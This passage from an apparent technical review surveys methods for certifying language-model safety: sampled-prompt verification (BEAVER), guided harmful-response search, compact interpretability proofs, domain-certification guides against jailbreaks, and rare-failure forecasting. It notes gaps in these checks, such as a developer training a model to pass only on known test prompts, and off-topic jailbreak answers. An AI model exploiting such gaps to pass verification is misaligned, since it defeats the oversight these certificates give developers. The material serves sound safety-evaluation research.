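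The developers could have verified every prompt in these distributions, which contain 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity. At the reported average speeds, measured while verifying 32 prompts at once, a full run would take about one hour for privacy and between five and six hours for each of the others. This would give the exact certified share, with no confidence interval. Sampling becomes necessary when the program can generate too many system prompts to check, and its jailbreak personas and instructions could produce many more than the developers included.

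The bounds for each prompt hold for the model's unmodified probabilities (a temperature of 1) and for responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens. Reasoning models write much more than this before they answer. For two such models, the developers sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten coding prompts and verified only the short answer that followed each chain. Among the chains whose draft code passed the oracle, 22% led to a certified risky answer in one model and 49% in the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so the models had not necessarily switched from secure to insecure code.

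### The gap left by open prompts

These intervals count open prompts as not risky, so their lower ends are valid bounds on the true risky share, but their upper ends are not. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on toxicity, the search certified 93 prompts as risky and 74 as safe, and left 133 open. The risky share of the sample is therefore between 31%, if every open prompt is safe, and 75%, if every open prompt is risky.

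A valid upper bound for the whole distribution comes from the safe prompts. One computes a lower bound on the safe share and subtracts it from 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this gives:

| Task | Risky / safe / open | True risky share of the sample | True risky share of the distribution, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 157 / 124 / 19 | 52–59% | about 46–64% |
| Insecure code | 97 / 57 / 146 | 32–81% | about 27–85% |
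| Toxicity | 93 / 74 / 133 | 31–75% | about 26–80% |

Most of the uncertainty on privacy comes from the sample size, so sampling more prompts would reduce it. On the other tasks, most of the uncertainty comes from the open prompts, and only a more thorough search would reduce it.

A more thorough search requires much more computation. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to 6,100 and reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99. Nearly all of the newly resolved prompts were safe, and the number of risky prompts rose only from 100 to 108.

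Restricting the claim to particular sampling settings can resolve more prompts with less compute. Deployed models often sample only from the more likely tokens, which concentrates the probability on fewer responses. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens (or fewer, if a smaller set makes up 80% of the probability), the number of unresolved coding prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, with about a quarter of the forward passes. The certificate covers the model only with those settings, which anyone who downloads the weights can change.

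### Is a proof for each prompt worth the effort?

The developers compare their search with a simpler verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The simpler verifier is also sound, but it certified only 4 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the search certified 93. With only 4 certified prompts, the lower bound on the risky share would be about 0.4% instead of 25.8%.

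A distribution certificate needs the search less than that comparison suggests. The simpler verifier has to find specific responses whose probabilities add up to 10%, which is hard when toxic responses can be worded in thousands of ways. A statistical test would only need to count violations in a sample. If 20 of 50 sampled responses violate the oracle, the true probability is almost certainly above 10%, because a prompt at or below that threshold would produce such a result less than once in ten million tries. The formula with $\eta$ shows that tests with a small error rate barely weaken a claim that already has a 5% chance of error.

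The search in *BEAVER* has a clearer advantage when the verdict on an individual prompt matters, or when violations are too rare to appear in a modest sample. It also finds specific violating responses and their probabilities. Although the search is described as deterministic, two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. *BEAVER* attributes this to small variations in the probabilities that the serving software returns.

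### Searching only for harmful responses

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful responses. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and use the difference between the model's average internal states on the two groups as the harmful direction. The search then favours partial responses that are likely and whose internal states point in that direction. The total probability of the harmful responses it finds is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm. If the harmful direction is a poor guide, the bound is smaller but still valid.

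In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. At a temperature of 1, ordinary sampling found no harmful response, so its 95% interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 0.052. The guided search proved that this probability is at least about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so the model can produce a harmful response, but the lower and upper bounds still differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

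A bound of this kind can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. The developers of *BEAVER* built their own version of the method and ran both searches on the first 50 prompts of two tasks, using a threshold of 10%:

| Task and model | *BEAVER*: risky / safe / open | Nazeri and colleagues: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
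| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

The threshold favours a search that starts with the most likely responses. The guided search is better suited to finding harmful responses so rare that sampling would miss them. Nazeri and colleagues leave prompt distributions to future work, but their bound could serve as the per-prompt verifier in the procedure above. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, 12 risky prompts out of 50 would show with 95% confidence that at least 13% of the distribution is risky. *BEAVER* certifies 19 prompts as risky, which would raise that lower bound to about 25%.

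### Why checked prompts do not settle the others

When the only evidence is a list of inputs and outputs, even many successful checks generally do not prove that a model is right on every prompt. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show why in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*.

Suppose that for each possible pair of opening tokens there is one faulty model, which answers correctly except on some prompts that begin with that pair. With BERT-tiny's vocabulary, there are about 930 million of these models. Each test prompt has only one opening pair, so a correct answer rules out at most one faulty model, and ruling out all of them takes at least 930 million tests.

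The argument matters only if the faulty models are realistic candidates. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that building them takes very little extra capacity. In a simplified transformer that reads strings of bits, one additional attention head in the last layer can recognise a chosen pattern and override the output. Allowing this head and six extra coordinates in the model's internal vectors makes the number of required tests grow exponentially with the input length, even for functions that a polynomial number of tests could identify among transformers without these additions.

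They also found scattered errors in ordinary trained models. They trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit numbers, and all passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On about 3.1 million further test cases, ten of the models made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two failed on the same case. Ten well-chosen cases would expose all ten models, but someone who didn't know where the errors were would need to test 3,010,601 random cases, about 96% of the total, for a 95% chance of catching every faulty model.

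The same paper explains that limiting the share of inputs on which the model fails avoids this problem, because a polynomial number of examples is enough. The number of failures can still be exponentially large. A 99% guarantee over those 3.1 million additions would allow about 31,000 mistakes, so models with five mistakes easily satisfy it.

In the two-level procedure, the verifier reads the weights only to analyse the sampled prompts. The evidence about the remaining prompts is still statistical, and it depends on the sample being drawn at random after the model is fixed. A developer who knew the sample in advance could train a model to pass verification on only those prompts.

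### Mistakes that invalidate the interval

The samples have to be independent. Suppose a developer takes ten requests and writes 30 paraphrases of each, and the verifier certifies all 300 prompts. If the paraphrases of a request always succeed or fail together, the sample contains only ten independent results. The correct bound is then $0.05^{1/10} = 74.1\%$, rather than the 99.0% that 300 independent samples would give. Drawing a new request and a new wording for every sample avoids this problem, as does treating each request and its paraphrases as one trial.

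The developer also has to decide what to claim before seeing the results. A model with a certified share of exactly 99% has a 4.9% chance of passing on all 300 prompts. If the developer draws ten samples and reports only the best, the chance of a perfect result rises to about 40%. Choosing the largest radius at which every prompt passed, or adding prompts until the bound looks good, creates a similar bias. Nazeri and colleagues plotted an interval as their sample grew, and its endpoints jumped when a harmful response appeared. The guarantee holds for a sample size chosen in advance, not for one picked after looking at such a plot.

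Reporting many intervals makes it likely that some are wrong. For an open model, Chaudhary and colleagues computed 894 certificates at 95% confidence, of which up to about 45 could be expected to miss the true value. In *BEAVER*, each of the 15 lower bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being too high, so the confidence that all 15 hold is guaranteed to be only 62.5%. Using the 99% intervals raises this to 92.5% and lowers the minimum risky shares only slightly, to 40.8% for privacy, 25.5% for code and 12.7% for toxicity. Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of claims gives at least $1 - \alpha$ confidence that all of them hold. For 15 claims, a perfect result on 300 prompts would then give a lower bound of 98.1% instead of 99.0%.

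Finally, the interval describes the oracle's verdicts, which may differ from people's judgments. LLMCert-B's bias detector for the profession prompts agreed with human judges in 76% of cases. If the same rate applied to the sampled responses, the true share of unbiased response sets could be 24 percentage points above or below the detector's figure. In *BEAVER*, raising the toxicity classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Taking more samples doesn't reduce this error, but the developer can estimate it by asking people to judge a random subset of the responses, and widen the interval to account for it.

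## Proofs whose bound holds for every prompt

When a developer verifies a random sample of prompts, the claim about the rest is only statistical. Proving a bound for every prompt requires an argument that covers them all without enumerating them. Researchers have based such arguments on the mechanism inside a small model, on a second model that does not receive the prompt as input, and on distances between a model's internal representations.

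### How a small transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each number is one token, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each transformer has one attention head, no feed-forward network, and 32-dimensional embeddings. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

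The weights show that the head gives larger numbers higher attention scores, whatever the last number in the sequence is. The score rises by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the one below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. On average, a number raises its own output score by about 22 points more than any other number's.

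In the sequence 10, 40, 25, 39, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 40, 23% on 39 and almost none on the rest. With average copying, 40 ends up about 12 points ahead of 39. The last number also affects the output directly, but only by two or three points, too little to put 39 ahead.

This description explains why the models usually succeed, but it doesn't prove how often they do. A proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, for any model with this architecture. Running the program is part of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

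### Brute force and a shorter proof

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Fix the largest number, the last number and a wrong output. If we ignore the small effects of word order, each position adds a separate term to a sum that is positive exactly when the correct output scores higher than the wrong one. Let $F$ be the total from the positions that hold the largest and last numbers, and let $g(a)$ be the term for another position that holds the number $a$.

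Suppose the model is right on both 10, 40, 10, 39 and 25, 40, 25, 39. Then

$$F + 2g(10) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad F + 2g(25) > 0 .$$

Averaging the two inequalities gives $F + g(10) + g(25) > 0$, so the model is also right on 10, 40, 25, 39, and the program doesn't have to check that sequence.

The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations. To account for order, the program uses the least favourable arrangement of each. This takes about 34 million operations, and the proved accuracy averages 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The bound is below the true accuracy because a sequence counts as correct only if all its simplified versions pass.

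The same proof works for longer sequences, giving average bounds of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ sequences of twenty numbers, which is more than the number of eight-token prompts for BERT-tiny, already far too many to enumerate. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

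A developer who only needs the average accuracy could estimate it by sampling, with much less computation. If a model is right on all 63 of 63 random sequences, its accuracy is at least 95.3% with 95% confidence. The proof removes the remaining 5% chance of error and identifies particular sequences on which the model is certain to be right.

### Why small errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 shorter ones whose cost grows roughly with the square of the vocabulary size. Some of the results for four numbers were:

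| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Shorter proof with a crude bound on the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The shorter proofs save work by bounding parts of the model separately and adding the worst cases, even when these can't occur on the same input. Suppose one part contributes 5 for some inputs and −5 for others, while a second part contributes the opposite, give or take 0.1. Their sum never falls below −0.1, but adding the separate minima gives a bound of −10.1.

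The averaging step reduces this loss. For each kind of input, the program moves the second part's average into the first part before taking the minima. In the example, the first part then becomes 0 and the second varies by only 0.1, so the bound is the correct −0.1.

Some errors are harder to fix. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, dominates the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can check that the remainder is small by computing the full product, but that is one of the computations a shorter proof should avoid.

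Gross and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the rest. They didn't know how the remaining parts combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

As a rough example, suppose 32 errors each have size 0.1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 3.2. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.57, so the worst-case bound is about 5.7 times too large. Three such steps in a row would make it about 180 times too large.

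A language model has many more steps. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones. Such arguments might scale better, but they would no longer give a proof. The cubic proof also relies on a single attention layer, because the positions are no longer independent after the first layer. Ataei's exact method for token substitutions has the same limitation for the same reason. Gross and colleagues planned next to add a feed-forward layer and study models trained on modular addition.

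### A second model that never sees the prompt

A developer can avoid analysing a large model's weights by controlling which of its responses reach the user. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to keep a chatbot on its intended topic. Its method, VALID, combines a general language model $L$ with a smaller guide model $G$ trained from scratch on text about that topic. The guide gives very low probability to responses about anything else.

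For a prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

1. The general model proposes a response $y$ with $N$ tokens.
2. The system computes $L(y \mid x)$, the probability of this response given the prompt, and $G(y)$, its probability under the guide, which doesn't receive the prompt.
3. It returns the response if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines to answer.

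The threshold $k$ limits how much more probable the response may be under the general model than under the guide. The largest permitted ratio is $2^k$ per token, as a geometric average.

Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the whole system returns $y$. If $y$ fails the test for prompt $x$, the system never returns it, and $M(y \mid x) = 0$. If $y$ passes, each attempt produces it with probability $L(y \mid x)$, and there are at most $T$ attempts. The acceptance rule then gives

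$$M(y \mid x) \le T \cdot L(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) .$$

The bound holds for every prompt of any length, including jailbreaks no one has written yet, because the prompt doesn't appear on the bound's right-hand side.

For example, suppose a medical chatbot uses $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, and an attacker wants a particular 20-token answer about tax fraud. The guide gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.01. The system accepts the answer only if the general model's average is at most four times as high, so the bound is $0.04^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-28}$. Three prompts might have these effects:

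| Prompt | Probability per token under $L$ | Chance that $L$ proposes the answer | Chance that the system returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 0.03 | $3.5 \times 10^{-31}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| Best possible attack | 0.04 | $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| Strong jailbreak | 0.9 | 12% | 0 |

The strong jailbreak fails because it makes the answer too likely under the general model. For a medical answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.25 under the guide, the bound is 1, so the certificate doesn't restrict it. The certificate is weaker for short answers. If the off-topic answer had three tokens instead of 20, its bound would be $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

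### One response or all forbidden responses

The bound applies to one exact wording, but there are an enormous number of ways to explain tax fraud. Adding the bounds for all forbidden responses of $N$ tokens gives $T \cdot 2^{kN}$ times their total probability under the guide. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, this sum is informative only if that total probability is below about $9 \times 10^{-13}$ for 20-token responses, or $6 \times 10^{-61}$ for 100-token responses.

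No one can list all forbidden responses, so Emde and colleagues use a finite test set of them. They call a system $\epsilon$-domain-certified on that set if every response in it has probability at most $\epsilon$, whatever the prompt. *BEAVER* does roughly the reverse, bounding the probability of all violating responses but only for sampled prompts.

The distinction affects how small $\epsilon$ has to be. For a system that receives ten requests per second and whose owner can tolerate one response from the test set per year, Emde and colleagues recommend an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. At roughly 315 million requests a year, each response in the test set is then expected to appear at most 0.3 times. But if the test set has 1,000 responses, the limit for the whole set is about 315 appearances, so the owner would need a much smaller $\epsilon$.

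### Certificates and refusal costs

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the general model and a guide with 184 million parameters, trained on about 200,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset. The off-topic test responses came from a dataset of general-knowledge questions.

When the threshold rejected 10% of acceptable medical responses, 95% of off-topic responses had bounds below $10^{-10}$. The same was true when the permitted topic was Shakespeare's plays or computing news. To bring the bound for every off-topic response in the medical test below $10^{-5}$, the system had to reject about 15% of acceptable responses.

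*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guide trained from scratch on limited data learns too little about language. Its method, PRISM, starts from the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. Because a pretrained model also gives high probability to off-topic text, the method fine-tunes it on 20,000 medical and 20,000 off-topic responses. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the probability of the medical responses and lowers that of the off-topic ones. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score.

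Both papers measure the cost with a benchmark of medical questions. A question counts as correct only if the general model chooses the right option and the system also accepts a correct written answer. The percentages were:

| Guide | No certificate | $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original results | 73.4 | 66.7 | 47.7 |
| VALID, rerun for the PRISM paper | 72.5 | 31.8 | 0.4 |
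| PRISM-GA | 72.5 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.4 |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues do not explain why VALID did so much worse in their rerun. The hardest off-topic response in the test set determines the threshold, so a different test set could have a large effect. PRISM-GA did far better than VALID in the rerun but slightly worse than VALID's original results, so its advantage on this benchmark is uncertain.

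Tests on real conversations give clearer support for the new guides. When the off-topic responses came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations with 25 language models, VALID rejected more than half of the acceptable medical responses at every informative value of $\epsilon$. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could both give informative certificates while rejecting fewer than 20% of them.

PRISM-BC's almost constant score needs careful interpretation. The proof still works with a classifier because it only requires a non-negative number that depends on the response alone. But a simple filter that reads only the response can give an even stronger certificate, because the system returns any response the filter always blocks with probability zero, whatever the prompt. Recognising forbidden responses that are missing from the test set is harder, and $\epsilon$ doesn't measure how well a guide does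 this.

The guides also distinguish topics better than they distinguish true statements from false ones. Zhang, Qian and colleagues reversed the correct answers to medical questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false answers. They scored each guide on separating true answers from false ones, using F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. VALID scored 0.64, PRISM-GA 0.72 and PRISM-BC 0.80. Llama 3.2 1B without fine-tuning also scored 0.72.

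### The same answer to different questions

A domain certificate can't express that a response is acceptable after one prompt and harmful after another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a good answer to "How often is a tax report due?" but a bad one to "How often should I shower?"

The limitation follows from the definition. The certificate assigns each response a single bound $\epsilon_y$, which must satisfy

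$$\epsilon_y \ge M(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x .$$

If the system gives the answer to the tax question with probability 0.9, then $\epsilon_y$ is at least 0.9, and the certificate barely limits the probability of the same answer to the shower question. A better guide can't change this, and PRISM has the same limitation. The problem could be serious for a medical chatbot, since "two tablets" may be a safe dose of one drug and a dangerous dose of another.

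Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the relevant part of the question. The guide could then reject "You should shower once a year" as off-topic. This helps when the model follows its training, but a user can ask for a one- or two-word answer.

### Measuring distance inside the model

In *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) compare prompts by their representations inside the model. They argue that no single distance between texts suits every task. For example, changing "I am happy" to "I am sad" reverses the sentiment but keeps the sentence structure.

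Let $h(x)$ be the model's internal representation of prompt $x$ at a chosen layer, and let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on that prompt. For two prompts drawn independently from the data, the average volatility is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\ell(x) - \ell(x')|}{d(h(x), h(x'))}\right],$$

where $d$ is a distance between representations. A model is knowledge continuous at this layer if $V$ is below a stated limit. The idea resembles a Lipschitz constant, but it limits the average ratio instead of the largest one.

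A guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. If two prompts are less than $r$ apart and their losses differ by more than $c$, their ratio exceeds $c/r$. This can happen for at most a share $Vr/c$ of random pairs:

$$\Pr\big[\,d(h(x), h(x')) < r \ \text{ and } \ |\ell(x) - \ell(x')| > c\,\big] \le \frac{Vr}{c} .$$

With $V = 0.02$, $r = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the limit is 0.4% of all pairs. If only 1% of pairs are that close together, up to 40% of the close pairs could still have very different losses.

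Sun and colleagues state a more specific theorem about prompts near a chosen reference set $A$. It assumes that $A$ has positive probability, that the average volatility is below the stated limit, and that distances in the representation space are bounded. They also give a simpler version for unbounded spaces. It concerns examples whose loss differs from that of a random example by more than $c$ on average, and limits their share among the examples within $r$ of $A$ to

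$$\frac{Vr}{c\,(1 - \Pr[A])} .$$

This bound can't hold in general. Suppose 1% of prompts have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. Each group forms a tight cluster in the representation space, and the two clusters are a distance of 1 apart. Only pairs from different clusters contribute to the volatility, so $V$ is about $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$. Let $A$ be the failing cluster. Every example within 0.1 of $A$ is a failure, and its loss differs from that of a random example by 0.99 on average. The true share for $c = 0.5$ is therefore 100%, but the formula gives 0.4%.

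The version for bounded spaces has the same problem, because its upper bound falls to zero as $r$ shrinks while the true share in this example stays at 100%. A low average can hide a small group that always fails, as with the Welsh prompts. The guarantee for random pairs still holds.

Even the guarantee for random pairs depends on estimating $V$ from labelled examples, since computing the loss requires the correct answers. The ratio can be very large when two representations are nearly identical, so a sample may miss the rare pairs that contribute most to the average. Sun and colleagues use bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data) to get a confidence interval for their certification algorithm. Bootstrap intervals generally have only approximate coverage, unlike Clopper-Pearson intervals.

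The result also depends on the layer and the unit of distance. Doubling all distances halves $V$, so models can't be ranked by $V$ unless their distances are comparable.

Knowledge continuity has stronger support as a training aid. Sun and colleagues added a penalty on volatility when training models to classify film reviews, and tested them with TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, with the penalty |
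|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 63.9% | 87.8% |
| T5 | 220 million | 53.9% | 89.3% |

Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by about one percentage point in all three models. The models were tested against a particular attack, so a different attack might succeed more often.

### What each method gives up

Compact proofs leave the model unchanged and establish how often its answers are correct, but they are limited to small models. The compute they need depends less on the number of prompts than on how well researchers understand the mechanism. The cubic proof would take roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations for sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's, which is feasible on current hardware. The larger obstacles are that language models have more layers and that researchers lack an equally complete explanation of what these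 models do with ordinary text.

Domain certification works with an 8-billion-parameter model because the proof uses only the model's responses and their probabilities. But the developer has to change the deployed system, as with erase-and-check, and accept that it will reject some good answers. The method suits a chatbot with a narrow topic and self-contained answers, where the main concern is that someone will use the chatbot for another purpose.

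Knowledge continuity requires neither a detailed explanation of the model nor a second model at run time, but it provides no worst-case guarantee. It limits only an average, so an attacker can look for rare pairs of prompts with similar representations but very different losses. A developer could still use it to find the layers where such pairs occur, then test or train the model on those prompts.

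## Rare failures and changes in the prompt distribution

A distribution certificate bounds how often a model fails on prompts from the distribution that supplied the test prompts. A model with a valid certificate can still fail many times in use, either because the certificate permits some failures and the model answers a huge number of prompts, or because users start sending different kinds of prompts.

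### How many prompts a low failure rate needs

If none of $n$ independent test prompts fails, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate $p$ has a simple form:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The last column shows how many failures each bound allows if the model answers a million prompts a day:

| Prompts tested, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures per day, at most |
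|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries daily. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

If even one failure would be a disaster, the relevant number is the chance of at least one failure in $N$ prompts, $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p = 3/n$ and $N = n$, this is about 95%. Passing $n$ tests therefore doesn't rule out a model that is very likely to fail at least once in the next $n$ prompts.

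At 18 seconds per certificate, as for GPT-2 small, proving the property for each of three million sampled prompts would take one machine about 1.7 years. If the verifier returns "unknown" on one prompt in a thousand, no sample size can bring the bound much below 0.1%.

### Sampling where failures are common

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare two ways to estimate a rare failure rate with fewer runs. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution $R$, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If $F$ is the set of prompts on which the model fails, then

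$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in F] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\frac{D(x)}{R(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \in F]\right].$$

Suppose one prompt in a million fails under $D$, and $R$ makes each failing prompt 100,000 times as likely, so one sampled prompt in ten fails. Each failure then gets a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 100 failures and give an estimated failure rate under $D$ of about one in a million.

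Wu and Hilton construct $R$ in two ways. One method uses gradients to find tokens that make the rare output more likely, and raises their probability at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through the set of prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination.

The estimate is correct on average if $R$ can produce every failing prompt, but a typical run may still give an estimate that is far too low. Suppose the model has a second weakness that is ten times as common under $D$ but that $R$ almost never reaches. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million, but nearly every run returns about one in a million, and nothing in the samples reveals the error. Drawing half of the prompts from $D$ would restore a valid bound, but if none of the $n$ prompts failed, this bound would be $6/n$, twice as high as with ordinary sampling.

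### Extrapolating from the model's activations

Importance sampling requires finding failing prompts, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hashes as random.

Activation extrapolation applies this idea to the last internal vector, which determines the next token. Wu and Hilton's main version records this vector for $n$ random prompts and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the rare token. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial vectors. The estimated probability is the share of these vectors that would produce the rare token.

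Uncorrelated parts may still take extreme values on the same prompts. Suppose the rare token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is this large on one prompt in 1,000. If both are large on the same prompts, the true rate is one in 1,000, but the method estimates one in a million.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random prompt, such as hexadecimal strings and sequences of Spanish tokens, and the rare event was always a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to get reference rates, then chose 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling was unlikely to find a single example.

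Both versions of importance sampling scored better than activation extrapolation, and all three scored better than ordinary sampling. An estimate ten times too low received a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference rates, which a developer who needed an estimate would not have.

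Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero, while activation extrapolation overestimated their probabilities. Their method starts with typical internal vectors. At each step, it keeps the vectors closest to producing the rare token, then randomly moves the ones it kept. If six steps each keep a tenth of the vectors, the estimate is one in a million.

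The new method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but its errors varied more between tokens. With roughly equal penalties for high and low estimates, it performed better on the one-layer and four-layer models and equally well on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, activation extrapolation performed better because its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their method's severe underestimates to the bell-shaped distribution it fits to the internal vectors, which can misrepresent how often extreme values occur. The reference rates are also rough, since a token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

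These experiments are far from practical use, because a developer could just block a single bad token. Parulekar and Liu describe other work from 2026 that covers whole responses. One method, by Angell and colleagues, alters the model's activations to make harmful responses to a fixed prompt more common. It then corrects for the change, as in importance sampling.

None of these estimates is a certificate. A 95% certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the model does, but the error of these estimates depends on whether the search found every important kind of failure, or on whether the fitted distribution is accurate where there is almost no data.

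### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

Jones and colleagues use the probability $q(x)$ that the model gives a harmful response to prompt $x$. This number carries information even when no sampled response is harmful. Let $Q(n)$ be the value of $q$ that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions

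$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-b}$$

when $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit $b$ and $c$ to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extrapolate to larger $n$. For example, suppose $-\ln Q(n)$ halves each time $n$ grows tenfold:

| One prompt in | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Chance of a harmful response, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

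A test with 1,000 prompts could supply the first two rows, and the last two would be forecasts.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests per substance. For most tests, $q$ was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest $q$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

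In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and counted any that contained a key term for making the substance. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

Researchers can use the same data to forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all prompts. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

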